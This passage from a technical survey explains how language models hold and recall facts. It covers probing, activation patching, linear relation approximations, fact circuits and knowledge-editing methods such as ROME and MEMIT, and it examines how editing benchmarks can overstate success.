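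Models can gain more from guessing on some questions than on others. In 345 questions about computer scientists, the model has to name the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author. The second part guards against guessing, but the right field alone still gets half a point. Since 62 of these researchers work on computer security, a model that named this field for everybody would score about 9% on these questions. In the hardest tier, where half the questions are of this kind, the typical model scored only about 8%, and Li accepts that some of this is luck.

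### Confirming a fact and producing it

A yes-or-no question gives a model much better odds than a recall prompt. Davidson and colleagues call the difference between the two abilities the generation-verification gap. They measure generation as the average probability that a model $m$ gives the correct answer. For verification, they show it correct and false answers, where $\alpha$ is the share of false ones:

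$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P_m(\text{yes} \mid \text{correct answer}) + \alpha\,P_m(\text{no} \mid \text{false answer})$$

A model can get $\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ of the answers right by always saying yes or always saying no, so its score is its accuracy minus this amount. If one answer in ten is false, a model must be right more than 90% of the time to show any useful ability.

Their models learned to confirm invented facts before they could produce them. The training loss fell steadily and did not show when this gap opened or closed. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. A model that fails a recall prompt may therefore still retain some trace of the fact.

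For basketball games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. When shown a score to judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. Random guessing would get 50% of these judgments right but would almost never produce a correct final score, so the 34-point difference exaggerates how much better the model judges scores than recalls them. Correcting for guesses with the formula used for cities and universities lowers the 84% to 68% and the difference to 18 points.

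Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of these games and ask GPT 5.4 about both answers. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases, only the false one in 2.4%, both in about 10%, and neither in the rest. Their calculation multiplies the two accuracies as if the errors were independent, which may not be true for a game that the model has stored almost nothing about.

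The choice of false answers matters as much as their number. An absurd answer, such as "banana" for the capital of France, is easy to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked commercial models whether a particular song had held a certain place in the U.S. charts in a given week. When the song was wrong, the models rejected it more often if it was a random top-ten song than if it had held that place a week earlier or later. Verification scores from two studies are comparable only if their false answers are about equally hard to reject.

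The gap also affects facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues continued training models on sentences that replaced the old answer with a new one, the models began producing the new answer. But when asked to check each answer, they often confirmed both. Testing with recall prompts alone would have suggested that the old fact was gone.

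## Finding where a model holds an attribute

Recall scores depend only on a model's output. To find where the model connects Anya with Princeton, researchers read or change the hidden states it computes while producing its answer.

A relation table helps by supplying pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", or only in the relation, such as a prompt about France's capital and one about its language. Any difference between the hidden states for the two prompts must come from that change. The table also lists the right answer to each prompt, so researchers can predict how the answer should change if they transfer only the subject, or only the relation, from one prompt to the other.

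### Reading attributes at each point in a biography

A linear probe takes a hidden state $h$ and predicts an attribute from it:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\,(w_a \cdot h + b_a)$$

Researchers use examples to fit a vector $w_a$ and a number $b_a$ for each possible value, without changing the model's layers. They keep the probe simple so that a high score reflects what is in the hidden state, not the probe's ability to work out the answer.

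Allen-Zhu and Li fed bioS biographies to their trained models and took the final layer's hidden state at six places, each just before one of the attributes. From each hidden state, they tried to predict the attributes still to come. They also allowed a small adjustment to the input token embeddings, so they call their probes nearly linear.

If a probe can read the employer right after Anya's name, the model has connected Meta with Anya herself and not just with the details that come in between. The table gives the percentage of first tokens that the probes predicted correctly for two versions of the training text. One has a single biography per person. The other has five reworded biographies per person, which use the full name in every sentence and keep the standard sentence order.

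| Place of the probe | Employer, one biography | Employer, five biographies | Work city, one biography | Work city, five biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the birth city | 1.2 | 99.6 | 15.4 | 65.1 |
| Before the university | 1.3 | 99.7 | 14.9 | 67.2 |
| Before the major | 2.4 | 99.7 | 13.0 | 68.6 |
| Before the employer | 99.5 | 100 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Before the work city | – | – | 100 | 99.9 |

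The best guess would be right 1.5% of the time for employers and 14.8% for work cities. With one biography per person, the probe therefore can't read the employer until just before it appears. By the major, the text has given enough details to identify almost everyone, but the probe still reads the employer correctly only 2.4% of the time. The model seems to compute the employer only when the sentence needs it.

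With five reworded biographies, the employer is readable almost from the start, but the work city is not. The city's score is 58.8% just before the birth date, rises slowly, then jumps to 99.9% once the text names the employer. The model has tied Menlo Park to Meta instead of to Anya. When Allen-Zhu and Li also shuffled the sentences, so that the work city often came first, both attributes were readable more than 99% of the time from the first position.

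A fixed order can create such ties even between unrelated attributes. In another version of bioS, Allen-Zhu and Li always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major and the employer before the work city, but shuffled the order of the three pairs. The later attribute in each pair became much easier to read after the earlier one had appeared. This happened even with birth cities, which the program draws independently of birth dates.

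These probes depend on the wording of the biography, because a phrase such as "was born on" can make the date easier to read. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also ran a test with only the person's full name as input. The accuracy of these name-only probes closely matched the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning, which supports their explanation of why a model can recite a biography and still fail the questions.

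A low score shows only that this kind of probe can't extract the attribute, which the hidden state may still contain. Allen-Zhu and Li partly addressed this by also letting the probe adjust the model's attention weights, and this made no significant difference.

A high score can also mislead, because a probe may memorise the table's entries. Huang and colleagues trained probes on Llama2-7B's hidden states for cities. On the same cities in new sentences, the probes were 100% accurate for all six attributes. On new cities, accuracy was 96% for the continent, 78% for the country and only 13% for the longitude. A probe trained on Paris can give its longitude by recognising Paris, even if nothing in the hidden state represents longitude.

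### Swapping hidden states between prompts

A probe leaves the model's answer unchanged, so it can't show whether the answer depends on the hidden state. Meng and colleagues tested this with causal tracing. They let the model complete a sentence about the Space Needle and saved its hidden states. Then they ran the sentence again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but put back one saved hidden state at a time. If "Seattle" became likely again, the restored state carried information that the answer depended on. Restoring states had the largest effects at the last token of the subject in the middle layers and at the end of the prompt in the late layers.

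A drawback of noise, as Huang and colleagues point out, is that most possible changes to a hidden state give it values that no real input would produce, and a model's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Taking the replacement values from a matched prompt avoids this problem.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, did this with four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters and eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, languages, past tenses and chemical symbols. At every second layer, he replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with the one from another prompt. The table shows the possible outcomes for a model completing "The capital of France is".

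| Source of the inserted state | What differs | Answer if the difference carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Japan | subject | Tokyo |
| Language of France | relation | French |
| Language of Japan | both | French if only the relation carries over, Japanese if both do |

The relation started to control the answer at a much earlier layer than the subject did. Agarwal counted a swap as effective from the first layer where it changed more than 40% of the answers, provided that it also did so at the next tested layer.

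| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap varied. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was 12 layers at a threshold of 40% and 4 layers at 50%.

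Inserting the state from "language of Japan" at the most effective middle layer made the model apply the new relation to the old subject, giving "French", in 79% to 86% of such swaps. At most 11% gave "Japanese". The state at the end of the prompt therefore carried the request for a language but not yet a particular language. This fits Variengien and Winsor's experiments, which transferred a question from one prompt to another through the middle layers.

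Agarwal also swapped the hidden state at the subject token, replacing the state for "France" with the one for "Japan". In early and middle layers, this changed the answer to match the new subject (here, Tokyo) in 90% to 100% of cases, while swapping the last token's state did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, the pattern reversed. Agarwal concludes that information about the subject is available from the start but reaches the end of the prompt only in the late layers.

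That conclusion holds for the subject's identity, but it doesn't show that the early layers have already retrieved "Tokyo". In the first layers, the hidden state for "Japan" is little more than the word itself, so inserting it has almost the same effect as writing "Japan" in the prompt. The experiment is more informative about the layer at which this position stops affecting the answer, because by then the model has passed on the information it needs.

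Swaps in late layers at the end of the prompt have a similar weakness, because they show where the answer ends up but not where the model retrieved it. By then the hidden state contains the answer, so replacing it mostly substitutes another answer. Agarwal found that even states from unrelated prompts could overwrite the answer in the last layers.

### Approximating a relation with one formula

Hernandez and colleagues asked what computation takes a model from the subject to the attribute. Let $s$ be the hidden state at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and $F(s, c_r)$ the final hidden state from which the model predicts the attribute when the prompt $c_r$ asks for relation $r$. Many layers lie between them, but for some relations a single linear formula gives nearly the same result:

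$$F(s, c_r) \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ comes from the model itself. For eight subjects with known attributes, Hernandez and colleagues computed how small changes in each number of $s$ affect each number of $F$, and averaged the results:

$$W_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i}, \qquad b_r = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(F(s_i, c_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i} s_i\right)$$

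The averages predict the direction of a change well but underestimate its size, so the predicted change is multiplied by a factor $\beta$, with one value for each model. For example, the method can use eight musicians and their instruments to produce a formula, which researchers then apply to the hidden state for Miles Davis. The formula is faithful for that subject if it gives the same answer as the model, "trumpet".

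The full formula was faithful for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. Formulas that only added a fixed vector did worse, and so did the full formula when applied to the subject's starting vector instead of its hidden state in a middle layer. Earlier layers must therefore add information to the subject's vector that the formula uses.

The method failed for company CEOs. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear formula at any layer the researchers used matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The other failures were also mostly on relations whose attributes are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in a single layer, so it may retrieve them in several steps. GPT-J clearly stores the CEOs it can name, so failing to find a formula is not evidence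 that a model lacks the attribute.

The choice of layer also matters. For the sport an athlete plays, the formula worked in layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. The formula kept working in later layers when the prompt left out "plays the sport of", so that the sport followed the name directly. This is probably because the late layers prepare the next word. After "Lionel Messi", that word is normally "plays", and preparing it may displace information about football.

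To test whether the model uses what the formula describes, Hernandez and colleagues ran it backwards. If $o$ is the final hidden state that gives "trumpet" and $o'$ the one that gives "guitar", the change needed in the subject's hidden state is

$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W_r$. Adding $\Delta s$ to the state for Miles Davis should make the model say that he plays the guitar. Relations with faithful formulas were usually also those where this worked, with a correlation of 0.84 when the researchers chose the settings that gave the most successful changes. The correlation was weaker when they chose the settings for faithfulness. For almost all relations, the formula was better at changing answers than at predicting them.

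### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A change that produces the right new answer may also alter much else about the subject. Huang and colleagues measure this in their RAVEL test by asking the model about a city's other attributes after each change. Suppose a method is said to have found the part of a hidden state that holds a city's country. The researchers replace only that part of the state for Paris with the same part of the state for Tokyo. The model should then give Japan as Paris's country, but still give French as its language and Europe as its continent, because the change targeted only the country.

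The cause score is the share of prompts about the targeted attribute $A$ on which the answer changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the answer stays the same:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P\big(\text{answer about } A = A_{\text{Tokyo}}\big)$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} P\big(\text{answer about } B = B_{\text{Paris}}\big)$$

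Here Paris and Tokyo stand for any pair of cities, and five is the number of other attributes. The combined score is the average of the two scores.

The best methods learn which part to replace. They look for a small set of directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, and replace only what lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{Paris}} - W^{\top}W h_{\text{Paris}} + W^{\top}W h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

One version, DAS, chooses the directions that most reliably change the targeted answer. Huang and colleagues added a version, MDAS, that is also penalised for changing the other answers. These are the results, in per cent, for cities that neither version was trained on.

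| Targeted attribute | DAS, cause | DAS, isolation | MDAS, cause | MDAS, isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |

The DAS change left only 30.1% of the other answers intact, so it replaced much of what the model associates with Paris. A researcher who measured only the cause score would miss this and conclude that DAS had found the country. MDAS leaves far more of the other answers intact but changes the country less often.

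Like recall, the combined score needs a baseline. A method that changed nothing would have an isolation score near 100% and a cause score near zero, so its combined score would be about 50%. Across all five kinds of subject in RAVEL, MDAS scored 60.1% on new subjects, while replacing the whole hidden state scored 40.5%. On new verbs, MDAS changed almost nothing and scored 49.5%, with an isolation score of 90.2% and a cause score of 8.8%.

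Country and language were hard to separate, and so were latitude and longitude. All five methods that used labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is in the model rather than in any one method. Some of the overlap comes from the table, because most time zone names start with a continent, as in "Europe/Paris".

RAVEL also penalises some changes that would make sense. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but the test requires the continent to stay the same when the country changes. That is reasonable for finding out whether a model holds the two attributes separately, but it would be a poor requirement for an edit that is supposed to leave the model with a consistent set of facts.

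### Tracing the connections that carry a fact

The methods so far examine one hidden state at a time. Ou and colleagues looked for the connections that carry a fact through the whole model, and tracked them as the model learned their invented biographies. They treated the model as a network whose nodes include feed-forward networks and attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes and 32,491 connections between them. A circuit is a subset of the connections that can do a task largely on its own.

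For each of three relations (city, major and company), they paired a normal prompt such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of" with a corrupted one about another person, whose name had the same number of tokens. They measured how much higher the model scored the right city than the other person's city. Then they estimated how much each connection contributed to that difference. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the edge score is

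$$S(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{5}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. The loss $L$ is the score difference with its sign reversed. The sum measures how sensitive $L$ is to the input of $v$ at five steps from the corrupted prompt $z'$ to the normal one $z$. A connection gets a high score if it carries something different for the two people and the answer depends on it. This is much faster than switching off every connection in turn, but it is an approximation.

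The researchers kept the highest-scoring connections, enough to reach more than 70% of the whole model's performance. That took 8,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, a quarter of the total, and 50,000 in Phi-1.5, about 6%. These circuits are too large to follow by eye. The researchers tested the circuits' recall with the lenient Hit@10 measure, on people they had not used to find the circuits.

Ou and colleagues divide learning into two phases. In the formation phase, importance quickly becomes concentrated in fewer connections. In the optimisation phase, the set of important connections changes little, while recall continues to improve. The second phase began after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small, after four in GPT-2 Medium and after one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. To test whether the choice of connections mattered, they took circuits from different points in GPT-2 Small's training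 and used each one throughout training. Circuits from the second phase eventually performed 54% better on average than those from the first.

The early circuits are hard to interpret. Before the model has learned where anyone lives, the difference between its scores for the right city and the other person's city is mostly noise. The connections with the highest scores at that stage may therefore have little to do with recall, which could explain part of the later concentration.

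Like the whole model, the circuits recalled new facts about celebrities better than facts about invented people. How often a person appeared in training also affected recall, but it apparently didn't affect which connections the model used. Circuits found with people who appeared once worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits found with that group. Circuits found with frequently mentioned people still did poorly on people who appeared once. Ou and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves facts about both groups in the same way, but that its hidden states for rarely mentioned people contain too little information to retrieve.

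### Recall as a sum of contributions

A circuit shows which components matter, but not what each adds to the answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured this in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The components add their outputs to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and the model scores each possible next token from the total. The score of an attribute $a$ is therefore roughly a sum:

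$$\text{score}(a) \approx \sum_h\sum_j u_a\cdot\Delta_h(j) + \sum_\ell u_a\cdot m_\ell$$

The vector $u_a$ is the one with which the model scores $a$, $\Delta_h(j)$ is what attention head $h$ brings from token $j$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$. Chughtai and colleagues split each head's contribution between the tokens of the subject and those of the relation. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four sources of the answer:

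| Component | Where it reads from | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Italy, Rome |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Italy, Spain and other countries |
| Mixed heads | both | countries, with Italy ahead |
| Feed-forward networks | the end of the prompt | many countries |

None of the four is reliable alone. Subject heads also bring up irrelevant facts about the Colosseum, and relation heads also make wrong countries more likely. The model answers "Italy" because all four make it more likely. Subject heads don't select facts to fit the question, so when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still makes "basketball" more likely.

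This method counts only direct contributions, so it misses a head that affects the answer by changing a later head's input. The test also used a small, handwritten set of facts for which the model already ranked the correct answer in its top ten. In larger models, relation heads seem to depend more on the subject.

The theory of Ravfogel and colleagues also involves a sum, but in a different place. They proved that a one-layer model can recall $R$ relations for $N$ subjects if each subject's vector has $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions. In their construction, the vector contains all of the subject's attributes, and a small feed-forward network selects the one that matches the relation. Small models they trained on invented facts developed a similar structure. When the researchers gave the subjects new vectors for a new set of facts, the feed-forward network could still select the right attributes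 without further training, which shows that it had learned how to select an attribute rather than the facts themselves.

This construction can't work the same way for Anya, because no single token identifies her. A model would first have to combine the parts of her name into a vector in which it could find her attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that large models may build such vectors in their middle layers. Their proof also assumes that no two subjects share an attribute under the same relation, but in bioS about 500 people share each birth city.

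Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, looked for the relation instead of the attribute. They trained probes to tell five relations apart, such as "child" and "spouse", from the model's state just before it named the second entity in a sentence. The best probes used each attention head's contribution separately and reached 91% accuracy, compared with at most 87% for the combined attention output. Probes that used only what the heads had read from the last token of the first entity's name were about 65% accurate, so most of the remaining information about the relation must come from other words.

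These studies broadly agree that a model gathers facts about the subject at the subject's own tokens, that the relation reaches the end of the prompt from other words, and that later attention heads bring the attribute there. The two-stage timing that Agarwal found would be expected if the relation first raised the scores of all languages and the subject then singled out French. Ou and colleagues sorted attention heads by nearly the same rule as Chughtai and colleagues. They found that heads reading from the subject were almost absent at first and multiplied during the formation phase, while relation heads declined. Learning the new biographies seems to have involved learning to read from the names.

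The two accounts differ on how a model ignores facts the question did not ask for. In the account of Chughtai and colleagues, "basketball" gets some support whatever the question, and when the question asks for a country, the model answers with one because countries get more support. In the construction of Ravfogel and colleagues, the feed-forward network blocks everything except the requested attribute. A large model could do both, and none of these experiments shows how much each contributes.

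There is also some agreement about which relations are difficult. Popovič and Färber found that the success of their probes was related to the range of values a relation can take, and Hernandez and colleagues suspected the same in the case of CEOs. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the route from subject to attribute runs in one direction, so training a model to get from the Colosseum to Italy does not help it get from Italy to the Colosseum. This may explain why Calderon and colleagues found that models recall fewer facts when a question reverses the direction of the original text.

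### Why a readable attribute may go unused

Once a model has been trained on varied biographies, a probe can read all six of Anya's attributes from her name. But when the model is asked where she was born, only her birthplace should affect the answer. A probe can use any pattern that distinguishes the people in its training examples, while the model's answer depends only on the patterns that its later layers respond to.

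For example, in RAVEL, probes identified the continent of new cities with 96% accuracy, but when Huang and colleagues swapped the directions that a related kind of probe had found, the model's answer for the continent changed in only 21.0% of cases. The comparison isn't exact, because they measured the probes' accuracy at layer 7 and made the swaps at layer 16. But DAS changed the continent in 86.4% of cases at layer 16, so the answer could be changed at that layer, and the probe had found directions that had less effect on it.

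A model can give a wrong answer even when the right one can be read from its hidden state. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J on 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice and then asked for the fact. When the prompt said twice that the capital of England is Oslo, for example, the model repeated Oslo, although London could be read from the hidden state for England. The model's first choice was correct on 2% of the prompts. The researchers' linear formula, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the right answer first on 54% of them and in the top three on 71%.

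In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) tested whether the patterns that are best for reading a value from a model are also best for changing its answer. They used ten models and 15 tasks, three of which came from RAVEL's continents, countries and languages. For each task, they looked for a single direction inside the model that separates one value from another, such as Asia from Europe. One method averaged the differences between the model's hidden states after it received each value. Another averaged the differences between gradients, which measure how the model would have to change to make each value more likely.

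Directions from hidden states were best at detecting which value was present, while those from gradients were best at changing the model's output. Hidden states contain everything that happens to accompany "Asia", which helps to recognise it, but gradients measure only what affects the prediction. The comparison slightly favours gradients because a change has to take effect before the answer appears. Researchers can compute gradients at that point, whereas they have to put "Asia" or "Europe" into the text before the hidden states differ.

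If changing a model's internal state at some point changes its answer, researchers can control the output from that point, but the model may normally reach its answer by another route. The formula of Hernandez and colleagues could often change answers that it failed to predict, and in the last layers almost any inserted state can replace the answer. A successful change also leaves open whether the point where it was made is a good place to edit the fact permanently.

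## Edit requests and their standard tests

An edit changes a model's weights, so it can affect any later answer, including answers about other subjects. To test an edit, researchers need the old and new attributes, along with prompts for facts that should change and facts that should not.

### From a row to an edit record

Meng and colleagues edited a language model to change its stored location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The example below has the same parts as a record in CounterFact, their dataset of false facts, but its prompts are invented.

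| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | the Space Needle |
| Relation | city where a landmark stands |
| Old attribute | Seattle |
| New attribute | Paris |
| Direct prompt | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" |
| Two rewordings | "The Space Needle stands in the city of"; "It rained all Tuesday. You can find the Space Needle in" |
| Ten prompts about similar subjects | the direct prompt with Pike Place Market, the Smith Tower, the Columbia Center, the Rainier Tower, the Museum of Pop Culture, Benaroya Hall, Lumen Field, T-Mobile Park, Climate Pledge Arena, and Chihuly Garden and Glass |
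| Three openings for free text | "The Space Needle is surrounded by"; "The quickest way to the Space Needle is"; "After a visit to the Space Needle, many tourists" |
| Reference texts | Wikipedia articles about things in Paris |

Meng and colleagues built their records from Wikidata facts and hand-written templates. They drew each new attribute from the other attributes of the same relation, so a city is always replaced with another city. To find similar subjects, they searched Wikidata for entities that share the old attribute. A model's hidden states for two Seattle landmarks are probably similar, so an edit to one is more likely to change the other than to change a random subject.

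The free-text openings test whether the model uses the new fact when it writes about the subject without being prompted for the city. Researchers check this by comparing the words it uses with those in the reference texts. They also measure repetition, because some edits make a model repeat one word over and over.

A record for changing Anya's birthplace from Princeton to Madison would be easier to fill, because anyone else in bioS who was born in Princeton can serve as a similar subject.

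### Success, generalisation and locality

For record $i$, let $a_i$ be the old attribute, $a_i^*$ the new one, $d_i$ the direct prompt, $R_i$ the rewordings and $S_i$ the prompts about similar subjects. The edited model gives probabilities $p'$. CounterFact's three main scores compare the two attributes:

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[p'(a_i^*\mid d_i) > p'(a_i\mid d_i)\big]$$

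$$\text{generalisation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{r\in R_i}\mathbf{1}\big[p'(a_i^*\mid r) > p'(a_i\mid r)\big]$$

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{s\in S_i}\mathbf{1}\big[p'(a_i\mid s) > p'(a_i^*\mid s)\big]$$

These scores do not require the model to write the new attribute. If the edited model gives the new attribute "Paris" a probability of 3%, the old attribute "Seattle" 2% and "the" 20%, the edit counts as a success, although the model would continue with "the". Strict success requires an exact match between the model's own answer and the new attribute.

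The comparison scores also need a baseline. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false attribute a higher probability than the true one on 22.2% of CounterFact's direct prompts, and it gave the true one the higher probability on only 78.1% of the prompts about similar subjects. Choosing between the two attributes at random would score about 50% on all three measures.

### What zsRE and CounterFact can detect

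Most editing experiments use CounterFact, zsRE or both. zsRE is an older collection of questions and answers that researchers adapted for editing. Each record has a fact to insert, one rewording and one unrelated fact. The inserted facts are mostly true, so the edits resemble correcting a model's errors in practice. Researchers usually score an edit by whether the model's top prediction is right, which is closer to strict success.

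zsRE is poor at detecting edits that spread to similar subjects, because its unrelated facts come from random records. When Meng and colleagues tested several editing methods on GPT-2 XL, none lowered accuracy on the unrelated facts by more than about one point.

CounterFact includes prompts about similar subjects, which show whether an edit has spread to them. On GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on every edit but gave the wrong result on nearly 90% of these prompts. CounterFact is also harder because the model initially assigns low probability to most of the new attributes. With true facts, an edit may only have to strengthen an answer that was already almost as likely as the model's top answer.

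In one example, Meng and colleagues edit a model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Two of the methods they tested also made the model describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist. Their own method did not change Millikan's field, but the edited model then generated text saying that Curie invented the first vaccine. This claim fits his new profession but was not part of the edit request.

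### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, changes one weight matrix $W$ in the feed-forward network of a middle layer. It treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which a vector that identifies the subject (the key) retrieves a vector with information about it (the value). ROME computes the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle at the last token of the name, averaged over short random openings. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it makes the smallest change to the matrix that connects the two:

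$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, so that the change disturbs common keys as little as possible. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once. MEMIT computes the best compromise between all the new facts and the old ones, and spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J).

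In the original results, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on reworded zsRE questions from 21.3% to 88.1% when making one edit at a time. MEMIT inserted 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J and succeeded on 96.7%. When ROME inserted the same facts one after another, it succeeded on only 21.0%, and GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

Recent papers report similar or better scores on the same datasets. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ten methods, including MEMIT, to make 2,000 edits at once in Llama 3 8B Instruct. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made 2,000 edits in successive batches in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens, and changed only those vectors.

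| Method, year and model | Dataset | Success | Generalisation | Locality before | Locality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 2022, GPT-J | zsRE | 96.7 | 89.7 | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| MEMIT, 2026, Llama 3 | zsRE | 92.3 | 88.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 |
| EngramEdit, 2026, LongCat | zsRE | 97.3 | 93.7 | 41.6 | 38.3 |
| MEMIT, 2026, Llama 3 | CounterFact | 97.4 | 80.3 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| EngramEdit, 2026, LongCat | CounterFact | 99.5 | 97.0 | 86.8 | 85.2 |

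The rows differ in model and number of edits, so they don't show which method is best. EngramEdit's high generalisation comes in large part from fitting each edit to several rewordings of the request, which the model writes beforehand. Cai and colleagues tested the method on other rewordings.

### Scoring with supplied answer tokens

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these high success rates hold up in ordinary question answering. They applied six editing methods to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each edit. Besides zsRE and CounterFact, they used QAEdit, their own set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. On QAEdit, they edited only answers the model had originally got wrong.

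They scored every edited model in two ways. In the usual procedure in editing research, the model receives only the question and predicts each token of the answer after being given the correct preceding tokens. It stops at the length of the correct answer, and the matching tokens are counted. In the realistic procedure, the model receives an instruction with the question and writes its own answer until it stops. Another language model then judges the answer.

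| Dataset | Average success, usual scoring | Average success, realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

The scores also fell sharply on the old datasets, so the new questions were not the main cause. The averages understate how well the better methods did, because two recent methods that store edits in added components, GRACE and WISE, mostly failed under realistic scoring. ROME on Llama 3 still succeeded on 82.0% of zsRE, 87.7% of CounterFact and 69.1% of QAEdit.

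Supplying correct tokens during scoring can inflate an edited model's score. For example, the answer to the QAEdit question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is Horacio Coppola. If each name is one token and the model begins its answer with "Walter", the scoring program marks that token wrong, but then replaces it with "Horacio" and has the model predict the next token. If the model now predicts "Coppola", it gets half the credit, even though its own answer would have started with "Walter".

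The effect grows with the length of the answer. If a model predicts each token correctly with probability $q$ when the earlier tokens are right, its expected score is $q$ when those tokens are supplied, but its chance of writing all $T$ tokens correctly is $q^T$. With $q = 0.8$ and four tokens, the expected score is 80% and the chance of writing the full answer correctly is 41%.

Yang and colleagues used 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 to separate the effects. Each row of the table differs from the row above it by one change to the scoring. The figures are percentages.

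| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| An instruction comes with the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

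Supplying tokens raised the scores of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 points, and those of the other two methods by more. Cutting the answer to the right length hid even more errors for every method except GRACE.

Some of those errors don't mean that the edit failed. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then repeated his name. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with April 1st, then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". A user would object to both answers, but in the first case the model produced the new fact. The last row is therefore the best measure of practical usefulness, while the row above it better shows whether the edit replaced the fact.

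### What locality scores miss

Llama 3's accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.6% to 43.3% after 2,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT. The inserted facts seem unlikely to have supplied the answers, since they were unrelated to the questions.

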